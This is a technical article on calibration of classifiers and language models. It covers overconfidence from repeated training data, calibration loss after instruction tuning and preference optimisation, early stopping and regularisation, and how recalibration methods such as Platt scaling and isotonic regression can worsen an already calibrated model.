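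Carrell and colleagues tested the idea on cars and trucks from a set of five million synthetic images. They trained a small ViT on 10,000 images for 100 epochs. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network for the same number of steps on a million images, using each image once.

The network trained on repeated images was well calibrated at first, with an ECE below 0.05 when its test error was still above 20%. After roughly 1,000 steps, its training and test errors moved apart and it became overconfident. By the end, its training error was close to zero, most of its predictions were in the highest confidence bin, and its test ECE was close to its test error. The network trained on fresh images had a low ECE throughout.

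The bound on the difference in ECE held for six kinds of architecture, including ResNets, DenseNets and MLP-Mixers, and in a ten-class version with 25,000 training images. It has been observed but not proved, and Carrell and colleagues say that neither claim is universally true. They used no data augmentation, which most image classifiers rely on. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves a related result under a stronger assumption. If a model's inputs, labels and outputs are distributed in almost the same way on training and test data, its binned calibration error must also be similar on both.

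Fresh data prevent most of the overconfidence because the network's loss on a batch it has never seen is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new cases. Training therefore reduces the test loss in the earlier table rather than the training loss. In that example, the logits would stop growing at about 2.2, because beyond that point extra confidence would add more loss on the fresh cases the network gets wrong than it would remove on those it gets right. With repeated data, the network has already adjusted to the labels, so these mistakes disappear from the loss.

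*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found the same split between training and test data in a different task. It examines seven networks that build three-dimensional scenes from images and estimate their own error at each pixel. The networks were overconfident wherever the true geometry was available for comparison. Training the part that outputs the confidence to the optimum of its loss made it calibrated on the training frames, but it was still overconfident on held-out ones.

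The account doesn't explain Hekler and colleagues' underconfident networks, since growing logits can only cause overconfidence. Label smoothing and strong augmentation change the training targets or images. A network that fits the altered data well isn't necessarily calibrated on the original data, so the claim that training ECE is near zero may not hold.

### Pretrained language models as classifiers

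A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D can be treated as the output of an ordinary classifier. Pretraining minimises log loss on a very large amount of text with relatively little repetition, so it resembles the run with fresh images. If Carrell and colleagues are right, the model should be well calibrated at this stage, and most measurements support this.

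Instruction tuning, which comes later in training, teaches the model to answer requests, usually by imitating good answers and then by optimising for human preferences or other rewards. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, before and after this tuning. They tested the tuned models both with a plain prompt and in the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns.

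| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat format | Accuracy, pretrained → tuned in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
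| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

Every tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its pretrained version. The average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with the plain prompt and to 0.220 in the chat format, so most of the increase came from tuning rather than from the chat format. After tuning, the smaller Gemma model's confidence carried almost no information about how likely it was to be right. Its ECE was 0.42, the same as that of a model that is always certain and is right 58% of the time.

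(Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these figures as covering all four options. The values fit the top answer alone, because the always-certain model would have an ECE of only 0.21 over all four options.)

Pretrained models' token probabilities are calibrated, but the percentages they write out are not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model a proposed answer and measured its confidence in that answer. The pretrained 27B Gemma model had an ECE of 0.043 when they took its confidence from the probability of the word "true", and 0.521 when they asked it to state a percentage.

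*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar decline in older and smaller models, where instruction tuning significantly worsened calibration on many measures of confidence. Multiple-choice probabilities from the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral were especially poorly calibrated. But on one question set, every model had an ECE of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure, so tuning doesn't necessarily remove all usable information about uncertainty.

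### Calibration over meanings

Open questions are harder to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different sequences of tokens, and the probability of either one isn't the model's confidence that the answer is Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues estimated that confidence by sampling 50 responses to each question, grouping those with the same meaning using simple text matching or another language model, and taking the largest group's share of the responses. If 35 of the 50 responses mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

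They ran more than 650 evaluations of this kind on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems. Only the pretrained models that gave short answers were reliably calibrated. Some of these had fewer than a billion parameters, and calibration error within this group had no visible relation to accuracy. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

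Nakkiran and colleagues traced the miscalibration to one stage of tuning by comparing three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was only pretrained. The second was also given supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on example answers. The third had both, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers a single family of models, but it holds the architecture constant.

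Reasoning at length before answering also worsened calibration, but it made pretrained models underconfident on the mathematical problems. Their most common final answer was nearly always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 responses. For example, if 30 responses give the same answer and the other 20 are scattered, the confidence in that answer is 60%, even though it is almost certainly right. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problems when they had to answer immediately.

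According to Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, a model needs to be able to predict the distribution of its own answers in advance to be calibrated. To test this, they trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to predict that distribution from the question alone. The models were usually well calibrated where the add-on predicted the distribution well. When the answer depended on a long calculation, the add-on's predictions were worse and the models were less well calibrated.

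### Rewards favour certainty

A small calculation shows why training on rewards can undo calibration. Suppose that, given everything a model can extract from a question, answer A is right with probability 60% and answer B with probability 40%. The model answers A with probability p. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 1. Expected log loss is lowest at p = 0.6. A model trained only for reward should therefore always choose A, which is the best policy for getting answers right but makes its probabilities useless as a measure of uncertainty.

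Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make this argument for the main methods of reinforcement learning, in which repeated updates give more and more probability to an answer with even a slight advantage. DPO has no explicit reward and minimises a log loss, but that loss is for predicting which of two answers people prefer. Once the model favours the preferred answer in every training pair, it can reduce the loss further by widening the difference, much as an image classifier does by enlarging its logits.

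Xie and colleagues tested the argument by further training a tuned four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three ways, using the same data from seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. It also made the model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, raising the AUC from 0.806 to 0.879. Training with reinforcement learning or DPO instead made the model's confidence less reliable.

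For tasks that require a written solution, they trained the model on its own correct solutions, which preserved its abilities better than training on the original answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% with the original answers but rose to 94.6% with the model's own. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the restored calibration may not extend to other tasks.

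Changing the prompt can recover part of the lost calibration without any training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced ECE by 0.098 on average when they read confidence from the probability of "true", and by 0.261 when the model chose a phrase such as "high" or "very low". The effect varied a lot, and for the smaller Qwen3 model, the ECE based on the probability of "true" barely changed.

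*SupportCal* (2026) corrects a tuned model by fitting a temperature without labelled answers, using other pretrained models as a reference. This approach depends on pretrained models being better calibrated than tuned ones, a view that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also endorses for multiple-choice tasks.

All of these 2026 papers on language models tested open models released in 2025 or earlier. The size of the effect in the leading models of 2026 is therefore uncertain, particularly because many of them reason at length before they answer.

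### Training conditions and architecture

Training alone can greatly change a network's calibration, as shown by comparisons that hold the architecture fixed, such as those of the small ViTs and of language models before and after tuning. Networks were generally calibrated when trained on log loss against the actual labels, as long as they did about as well on new cases as on their training cases. These conditions don't guarantee calibration, since the pretrained models that reasoned at length met them and were still miscalibrated.

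Minderer and colleagues make the strongest case that architecture separately affects calibration. They compared BiT models, a family of ResNets, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one BiT model, the ECEs after temperature scaling were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 across the three pretraining sets. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining explained why ViTs were better calibrated, so Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture did.

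Temperature scaling weakens that inference because it removes general overconfidence, the same error that repeated training on the same data produces. ECEs measured after scaling therefore can't show whether pretraining reduced that overconfidence. The inference is also weaker because all the BiT networks were trained further on the same ImageNet images, and the families differed in their training methods as well as their architectures.

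Hekler and colleagues found the opposite pattern between architectures on medical images. They adapted pretrained networks to four datasets, ranging from 780 breast ultrasounds to about 109,000 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections, but all the methods helped much less on three of the datasets than on the fourth, a set of skin images. An architecture's calibration on ImageNet is therefore a poor predictor of its calibration after retraining on a small specialised dataset.

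## Does the regularisation that gives the lowest loss also give calibrated probabilities?

Developers usually choose the strength of regularisation, and when to stop training, by the lowest loss on held-out data. This choice often leaves the model miscalibrated, so a well-tuned model may still need recalibration. The held-out loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and Berta and colleagues show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that these can reach their minima at different settings. The practical effect is usually modest. In their tests on images, a better stopping point lowered the final log loss by at most about 4%.

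### Two errors with separate minima

Let C be the calibration error and R the refinement error as training goes on. Their sum is lowest where the two slopes cancel:

slope of C = −(slope of R).

If refinement error is still falling where the loss is lowest, calibration error must be rising just as fast. Calibration error then can't be zero, because zero is its minimum and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum, not rising. So the model with the lowest loss is calibrated only if its refinement error has also levelled off.

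Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked its calibration and refinement errors on validation images. After the validation loss reached its minimum, refinement error kept falling, but calibration error grew faster, so the loss rose. Stopping at the lowest loss therefore minimised neither error. They trained the network without weight decay to make the effect easier to see, so the effect is larger than it would be in a regularised network.

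To separate refinement error from calibration error, they fit a temperature to the validation set after every epoch. The loss after temperature scaling estimates the refinement error, and the reduction in loss from scaling estimates the calibration error. Suppose the validation loss is 0.40 after epoch 50 and 0.45 after epoch 100, but scaling lowers these to 0.38 and 0.35. Ordinary early stopping keeps epoch 50, while stopping on the scaled loss keeps epoch 100 and ends with a loss of 0.35 after recalibration instead of 0.38.

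The temperature is a single parameter, so it overfits little, and Berta and colleagues found that fitting and scoring it on the same validation cases worked as well as cross-validation. But the method counts any miscalibration that a temperature can't remove as refinement error, as it would for the earlier logistic regression on two overlapping classes.

### Why too much regularisation makes a model underconfident

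Penalised logistic regression shows the mechanism exactly. The model minimises the average log loss plus ½λ‖w‖², where w is the list of coefficients. At the minimum,

average of (logit × (outcome − prediction)) = λ‖w‖².

The right-hand side is positive, so the model is underconfident on the training data, where outcomes tend to be higher than predictions when the logit is positive and lower when it is negative. A stronger penalty shrinks every logit towards zero, which moves every prediction towards 50%.

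Overfitting makes a model overconfident on new cases, and a penalty can cancel this effect. Suppose a feature splits cases into two equal groups with true rates of 80% and 20%, but the rates in the training sample happen to be 90% and 10%. Without a penalty, the model predicts 90% for the first group, which is too high. With λ = 0.072 it correctly predicts 80%, and with λ = 1 it predicts only 58%. Here the penalty that calibrates the model also gives the lowest loss, because the model separates the same two groups whatever the penalty. With many features, the penalty also changes their relative weights, which changes the refinement error.

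Berta and colleagues analyse that case for two equally common classes whose features follow normal distributions with different centres and the same spread. A linear model's expertise, a, measures how well the direction of its coefficients matches the ideal one, and it alone determines the refinement error. The model's confidence is the length of the coefficient vector, in units that account for the spread of the features. The model is calibrated exactly when its confidence equals its expertise. If a = 2, the model misclassifies about 16% of cases, and if its confidence is 4, dividing its logits by T = 2 makes it perfectly calibrated.

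Nothing in training makes calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at the same penalty. In one example, with half as many features as training cases and a lowest possible error rate of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then rescaling lowers the log loss by 2%. Across the problems examined, the reduction reaches 25% where the minima are far apart. As the penalty weakens, calibration error usually reaches its minimum first if most features are equally informative, and refinement error usually does so first if there are a few good features among many poor ones.

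Another theoretical analysis, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), compares the penalty that gives the lowest loss with the one that gives the lowest error rate. The models fitted with these two penalties had very similar calibration after temperature scaling. Among cases given the same predicted probability, the best possible prediction varied less for the model with the lowest error rate, which suggests that this model kept more useful information.

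### How much better stopping gains

Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of image network ten times on each of three datasets, this time with weight decay. The table gives the average test log loss. All the losses were measured after temperature scaling, so the differences come only from the choice of epoch.

| Network and data | Stopped on validation loss | Stopped on loss after scaling | Reduction |
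|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 3.2% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.8% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 2.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet, house numbers | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0% |

The CIFAR-100 gains are well outside the margin of error. Stopping at the lowest Brier score did about as well on CIFAR-10, because the Brier score reacts less to sharp changes in calibration error, but doing this gave no such benefit on CIFAR-100.

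Their tests on tabular data are more directly relevant to tuned models. For XGBoost, a standard multilayer network and RealMLP, they tried 30 random configurations on each of 196 datasets and kept the one that did best on validation data. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, temperature scaling still lowered log loss in most cases, even when log loss had been used to choose the configuration and decide when to stop training. Using the log loss after temperature scaling for both choices helped further on most of them. Tuning on log loss therefore doesn't reliably remove all the miscalibration in boosted trees.

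On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to show a clear advantage. With 10,000 rows, the validation set had 1,600 cases, and the same cases were used to choose the configuration, the stopping point and the temperature. On larger datasets, the largest deteriorations under the new rule were much smaller than the largest improvements.

### What four common regularisers do to the logits

Label smoothing, mixup, weight decay and focal loss all limit the growth of the logits. All except weight decay also change the training targets or the loss, so a model trained with any of these three would not produce the true probabilities even with unlimited data.

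Label smoothing moves a small share ε of the target probability from the correct class to all K classes equally. With ten classes and ε = 0.05, the target is 95.5% for the correct class and 0.5% for each other class. The loss on a training case is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by log(0.955/0.005) = 5.25, and any further growth raises it. If the true probability of a class is q, the best prediction under smoothed labels is

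(1 − ε)q + ε/K,

which is underconfident. With two classes and ε = 0.1, a true 99% becomes 94.1% and a true 70% becomes 68%. Undoing the first change takes a temperature of 0.60 and undoing the second takes 0.89, so no single temperature can restore both.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing made networks less overconfident, but also packed the training cases of each class into tight clusters in their internal representations. The logits then held less information about which other classes a case resembles. This did not hurt the network's own accuracy or calibration, but it made the network's outputs less useful for training a second network.

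Mixup trains the network on blends of two cases, with their labels blended in the same proportions. For an image made of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by only log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The network can't achieve this by making all its logits enormous, so its confidence has to fall on inputs between the two original images. One variant, RegMixup, adds the loss on the blends to the ordinary log loss, according to *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025).

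Weight decay penalises large weights without changing the labels, so the logits stop growing when the added penalty would outweigh the reduction in log loss. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay improved calibration before any correction. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, found that stronger weight decay made calibration worse after correction. They attribute this to the network compressing its internal representations too much.

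Focal loss replaces −log p with −(1 − p)^γ · log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. With γ = 3, the log loss is multiplied by 0.001 when p is 90%, so training does very little to raise p further. Unlike label smoothing, focal loss doesn't give the logits a finite target, but it sharply slows their growth. It isn't a proper scoring rule either. With two classes, γ = 3 and a true probability of 90%, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is only about 65%. Focal loss can calibrate an overfitted network only because this bias offsets the network's overconfidence.

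### Regularised networks after recalibration

If regularisation offsets overconfidence only on average, it may leave errors that temperature scaling can't correct. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on three image datasets and a collection of newsgroup posts. They compared plain training on log loss with label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on the absolute size of the logits. The table gives ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

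| Data | Plain log loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| House numbers | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before recalibration, plain training gave the worst calibration on every dataset. Afterwards it gave the best on all three image datasets, though its lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. On the newsgroup posts, the logit penalty was best. Temperature scaling barely changed the smoothed networks' probabilities because the fitted temperatures were close to 1. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but it was overconfident on the images it was least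 certain about.

Wang and colleagues argue that regularisation destroys information about which cases are hard. In plainly trained networks, the largest logit varied widely from image to image and tended to differ between images learned early in training and those learned late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty greatly reduced this variation.

The ECE figures alone don't prove that claim, because ECE doesn't measure refinement. Histogram binning, a more flexible correction than temperature scaling, also removed much of the difference, leaving the smoothed CIFAR-10 network with an ECE of 0.94% and the plain one with 0.74%. Much of the error that temperature scaling left in the smoothed network was therefore miscalibration that its single parameter couldn't correct. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of lost information. It reports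 that most methods meant to improve confidence estimates made misclassified cases harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse of focal loss, which gives more weight to cases the network already classifies confidently. This generally made the networks more overconfident before recalibration, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it gave a lower ECE than plain training after temperature scaling. It did not help on the other two datasets, so increasing overconfidence during training does not reliably lower ECE after recalibration.

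### Model rankings that reverse after correction

A developer who compares models before correcting them can therefore choose the wrong one. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, found many such cases when they trained networks to recognise 62 kinds of land use in satellite images. A single network's test loss was lowest after about two epochs, at 1.583, and rose to 2.831 by epoch 50. They then averaged each network's weights over its epochs, combined eight networks and applied temperature scaling. After these corrections, the loss was 1.494 for the networks stopped at epoch 2 and 1.305 for those trained to epoch 50. The error rate also fell, from 38.0% with each network stopped at its own best epoch to 34.9% with the epoch chosen after correction.

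Recalibration alone can't have caused most of that reversal, because temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. Averaging weights and combining networks can also reduce refinement error. But temperature scaling alone reversed the order of two learning-rate schedules on the same images at epoch 50.

Ranjan and colleagues trace the effect to noisy labels, which include wrong labels and cases whose features don't determine the label. A network keeps learning useful patterns from clean cases while it memorises the noisy ones. Memorising makes it overconfident on similar new cases, so its loss on new data can worsen even as its accuracy improves. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels, the fitted temperature rose as training went on, which fits this account.

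With clean CIFAR-10 labels, choosing the epoch after averaging and scaling gave a loss of 0.270, against 0.269 for the ordinary choice. Ranjan and colleagues expect little difference when labels have little noise, regularisation is heavy or data are abundant. For simple networks on five census prediction tasks, choosing the epoch this way lowered log loss by less than 1% on each task.

Similarly, in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), stopping all the networks of an ensemble together, based on the ensemble's loss, led to longer training. The individual networks could become less accurate and worse calibrated while the ensemble improved.

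### Regularise until calibrated, or refine and then correct?

A developer can strengthen regularisation until the raw probabilities match the observed frequencies, or choose the settings that give the lowest loss after recalibration and keep the recalibration step. The second approach sets the strength of regularisation by how well the model separates cases.

Training for refinement and correcting calibration afterwards works better when a network passes over noisy data many times and the developer can set aside a few thousand validation cases. Fitting the correction takes little compute, whereas changing the regularisation means retraining the network. The right strength of regularisation also varies between datasets. Wang and colleagues found that small changes in it could raise ECE sharply, and that strong focal loss could lower accuracy (59% against 73% for plain training on the newsgroup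 posts). *h-calibration* (2025) adds that no theoretical guarantee links regularisers of this kind to a measure of calibration.

Regularising towards calibration makes more sense when labelled data are scarce. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) points out that recalibration depends on the quality of the held-out data, which then can't be used for training. However, regularising frees fewer cases for training than this suggests, because a developer also needs held-out cases to set the regulariser's strength, unless cross-validation supplies them.

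Changes to training can also help where a simple correction fails. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies models that minimise the training loss on classes that overlap. Such a model can be nearly certain of labels that are partly random. A temperature low enough for the clear cases is then too low for the ambiguous ones. Chidambaram and Ge prove that temperature scaling gets worse as the overlap grows and, with very many classes, becomes no better than random. Training with a modified form of mixup can still give reasonably good calibration. The proof of failure covers only temperature scaling, so a more flexible correction might still work.

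*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar limit for language models. Up to a point, further fine-tuning that targets calibration can restore calibrated probabilities without reducing performance. Models fine-tuned beyond that point for better performance enter what the paper calls a "non-calibratable" regime. For these models, the paper's method adds an ECE penalty to the training loss.

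The two approaches can also be combined within one network. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) first trains the main part of the network to separate the classes. It then freezes that part and trains only a final linear layer, using an ordinary classification loss and losses that target calibration. This layer has many more parameters than temperature scaling, so it can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more data to do so reliably.

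## How can recalibration make a good model worse?

Recalibration makes a model worse when the fitted function lies further from the true frequencies than the original predictions did. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, define a quantity that measures this. Let c(p) again be the true frequency of positives among cases with prediction p, and let h be the fitted function. The recalibration risk of h is the average of (h(p) − c(p))², and it follows that

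expected Brier score after recalibration = refinement error of the base model + recalibration risk.

Recalibration replaces the base model's calibration error with its own risk, so it helps exactly when that risk is smaller than the error. If the base model is already calibrated, recalibration increases the expected loss by the full amount of the risk. The same holds for log loss, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence replacing the squared distance. More calibration data reduces some sources of risk but not others.

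### Noise in the fitted function

Take the simplest possible correction, which gives one group of cases its observed frequency. If the true rate is q and the calibration set has n cases, the observed frequency misses q by a random amount with variance q(1 − q)/n. A small miss of size d raises the expected log loss by about d²/(2q(1 − q)), so the average increase is

(q(1 − q)/n) / (2q(1 − q)) = 1/(2n).

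The true rate cancels out. A group that holds a share s of the cases has an average increase of 1/(2sn). Weighting each increase by its group's share and adding up all k groups gives k/(2n), whatever the group sizes.

Fitting a smooth curve with k parameters raises the expected log loss by the same amount. Near the best parameter values, the increase is ½ · (error)ᵀ H (error), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the family of curves includes the true correction, the errors of a maximum-likelihood fit have covariance H⁻¹/n by standard theory. The average increase is then half the trace of H · H⁻¹/n, which is again k/(2n).

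Let K be the log loss that the ideal correction would remove. Recalibration pays on average only if

K > k/(2n), or equivalently n > k/(2K).

The table gives the break-even number of calibration cases. The second column expresses K in percentage points for a model whose predictions are all near 50% and wrong by the same amount.

| Removable log loss K | Size of error near 50% | Temperature scaling (k = 1) | Platt scaling on logits (k = 2) | Beta calibration (k = 3) |
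|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1 points | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 2.2 points | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 points | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |

Recalibration needs very little data to improve a badly calibrated model. The twenty forecasts from the first section have a K of 0.033, so a two-parameter correction would break even at about 30 cases. For a well-regularised model with calibration errors below one percentage point, even several thousand cases may be too few.

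The calculation assumes that the calibration cases are independent, come from the same population as future cases, and were not needed for training. If the true correction lies outside the family, K should include only the loss that the family can remove, and the noise term changes somewhat. The formula also needs n to be much larger than k. In a very small calibration set, the predictions may separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, which makes the best-fitting slope infinite. Platt's original method guards against this by replacing the labels 0 and 1 with adjusted values before fitting (*Probability Calibration Trees*, 2018). With five positives and five negatives, these values are 1/7 and 6/7, so fitting to them does not push the curve to 0 or 1.

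The increase in log loss of k/(2n) is an average, and individual fits vary. When a two-parameter correction is applied to a calibrated model, about one fit in twenty raises log loss by more than three times the average. The calibration set doesn't reveal this increase, because on that set the correction appears to lower log loss by k/(2n) on average even when there is nothing to correct.

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, the longer version of their paper on beta calibration, propose a test of whether a model is already calibrated. It measures the area between the fitted beta curve and the identity map, and compares it with the areas that a calibrated model would produce by chance. A small area doesn't prove calibration, since the true correction might have a shape that no beta curve can match.

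Theoretical results on sample size are consistent with this arithmetic. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) measures calibration error as a root mean square, ε. Parametric scaling needs on the order of 1/ε² cases to bring the error down to ε, provided that some function in its family has an error that low. Histogram binning with B bins needs on the order of B/ε² cases, because it estimates a separate frequency for each bin.

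### A family without the identity map

Platt scaling on probabilities, σ(αp + β), has no identity map, so it can harm a calibrated model even with unlimited data.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its predictions p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By symmetry, the best-fitting curve σ(αp + β) equals 0.5 at p = 0.5, so β = −α/2. Minimising log loss also requires the errors σ(αp + β) − p to be uncorrelated with p. Solving for this condition numerically gives α ≈ 5.2 and β ≈ −2.6.

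| Original prediction (correct) | 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Platt scaling on probabilities | 7.3% | 11.1% | 26.1% | 50% | 73.9% | 88.9% | 92.7% |

The curve can't output anything below 6.9% or above 93.1%, so a patient with a 1-in-1,000 risk would receive a prediction of about 7%. Between 15% and 85%, the curve instead moves predictions away from 50%.

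The expected log loss rises from 0.500 to 0.505 and the Brier score from 0.1667 to 0.1676. Estimation noise would cause the same 0.005 rise in log loss for a two-parameter correction fitted to only 200 calibration cases, but here a larger calibration set doesn't reduce the increase. The average also doesn't show which decisions get worse. For example, a user who acts only on predicted risks below 5% would never act after recalibration.

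The damage depends on how widely the predictions are spread. If they all lie between 40% and 60%, a curve with α = 4 and β = −2 leaves them almost unchanged, so the method does little harm.

Kull and colleagues explain where the mismatch comes from. The calibrated odds of a positive at a given score depend on the ratio of that score's frequency among positives to its frequency among negatives. If the scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal variance, the logarithm of this ratio is a straight line in the score, and the S-shaped curve is exactly right. That assumption is reasonable for the unbounded outputs of a support vector machine. But probabilities stop at 0 and 1, and when they are already calibrated, the log ratio is the logit of the probability plus a constant, which is far from a straight line near 0 and 1.

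Beta calibration instead assumes a beta distribution for each class, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. The log ratio becomes a·log p − b·log(1 − p) + c. In the evenly spread example, the positives have density 2p and the negatives 2(1 − p). Both are beta distributions, and they give a = b = 1 and c = 0. Substituting these values,

σ(log p − log(1 − p)) = σ(logit(p)) = p.

Platt scaling on logits also includes the identity map, at α = 1 and β = 0, but fitting won't necessarily recover it exactly. On a calibrated model, Platt scaling on logits raises log loss by about 1/n and beta calibration by about 1.5/n, but these increases shrink towards zero as n grows.

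Kull and colleagues also show the difference on a real vowel-recognition dataset, where their naive Bayes model was already fairly well calibrated. Beta calibration learned a curve close to the identity, but the S-shaped curve worsened both log loss and the Brier score.

In a comparison on 41 datasets, recalibrating AdaBoost's standard-formula probabilities with the S-shaped curve made log loss worse on 14 datasets, while beta calibration made it worse on only one. These results don't fully isolate the effect of recalibration, because each recalibrated version averaged three copies of the model, each trained on two thirds of the rows. But both methods used this setup, so the choice of curve explains the difference between them. Many of these AdaBoost models were overconfident, and the S-shaped curve can't properly correct their extreme predictions.

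Software can make it hard to tell which version is in use. According to the scikit-learn guide, the "sigmoid" option takes the output of either the classifier's decision function or its probability method. For a boosting model trained with log loss, the decision function usually returns a logit and the probability method a probability, so the same option can be harmless or harmful depending on which one it uses.

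Measuring calibration error with too few bins can also hide a poor fit. Kumar and colleagues applied Platt scaling to an ImageNet classifier using 20,000 images and measured the remaining error on another 25,000. With 15 bins the error seemed to be about 0.02, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled inside the wide bins. With more bins it was at least twice as high.

### Ties and certainties from isotonic regression

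Isotonic regression has no fixed shape, so with enough data it can approximate the identity map as closely as necessary, but with limited data it fits a coarse step function instead.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten calibration cases the predictions 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. By chance, the positives are the cases at 35%, 55%, 75%, 85% and 95%. In order of prediction, the labels are

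0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

The first three cases have a frequency of 0 and the last three a frequency of 1. The 1 at 35% comes before the 0 at 45%, so isotonic regression merges the two cases at 50%. It also merges the cases at 55% and 65% at 50%, which leaves only three distinct predictions (0%, 50% and 100%) instead of ten. The table shows only the lower half because the upper half mirrors it. The last two rows give the expected loss over new cases with the same ten predictions.

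| Original prediction (correct) | Isotonic regression | Centred isotonic regression | Venn-Abers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 25% | 0% | 14% | 33% |
| 35% | 50% | 29% | 47% |
| 45% | 50% | 43% | 47% |
| Brier score: 0.168 | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.179 |
| Log loss: 0.504 | Infinite | Infinite | 0.538 |

Isotonic regression lowers the Brier score from 0.1425 to 0.100 on the ten calibration cases, but raises it by 0.0225 on new cases. Sun and colleagues prove that recalibration risk always splits into a calibration part and a part for lost "sharpness", which is the rise in refinement error. Of this increase, 0.0135 is new calibration error, because the cases recalibrated to 0% and 100% have true average rates of 15% and 85%. The other 0.009 is refinement error from merging different predictions, such as 35% and 65%, which both become 50%.

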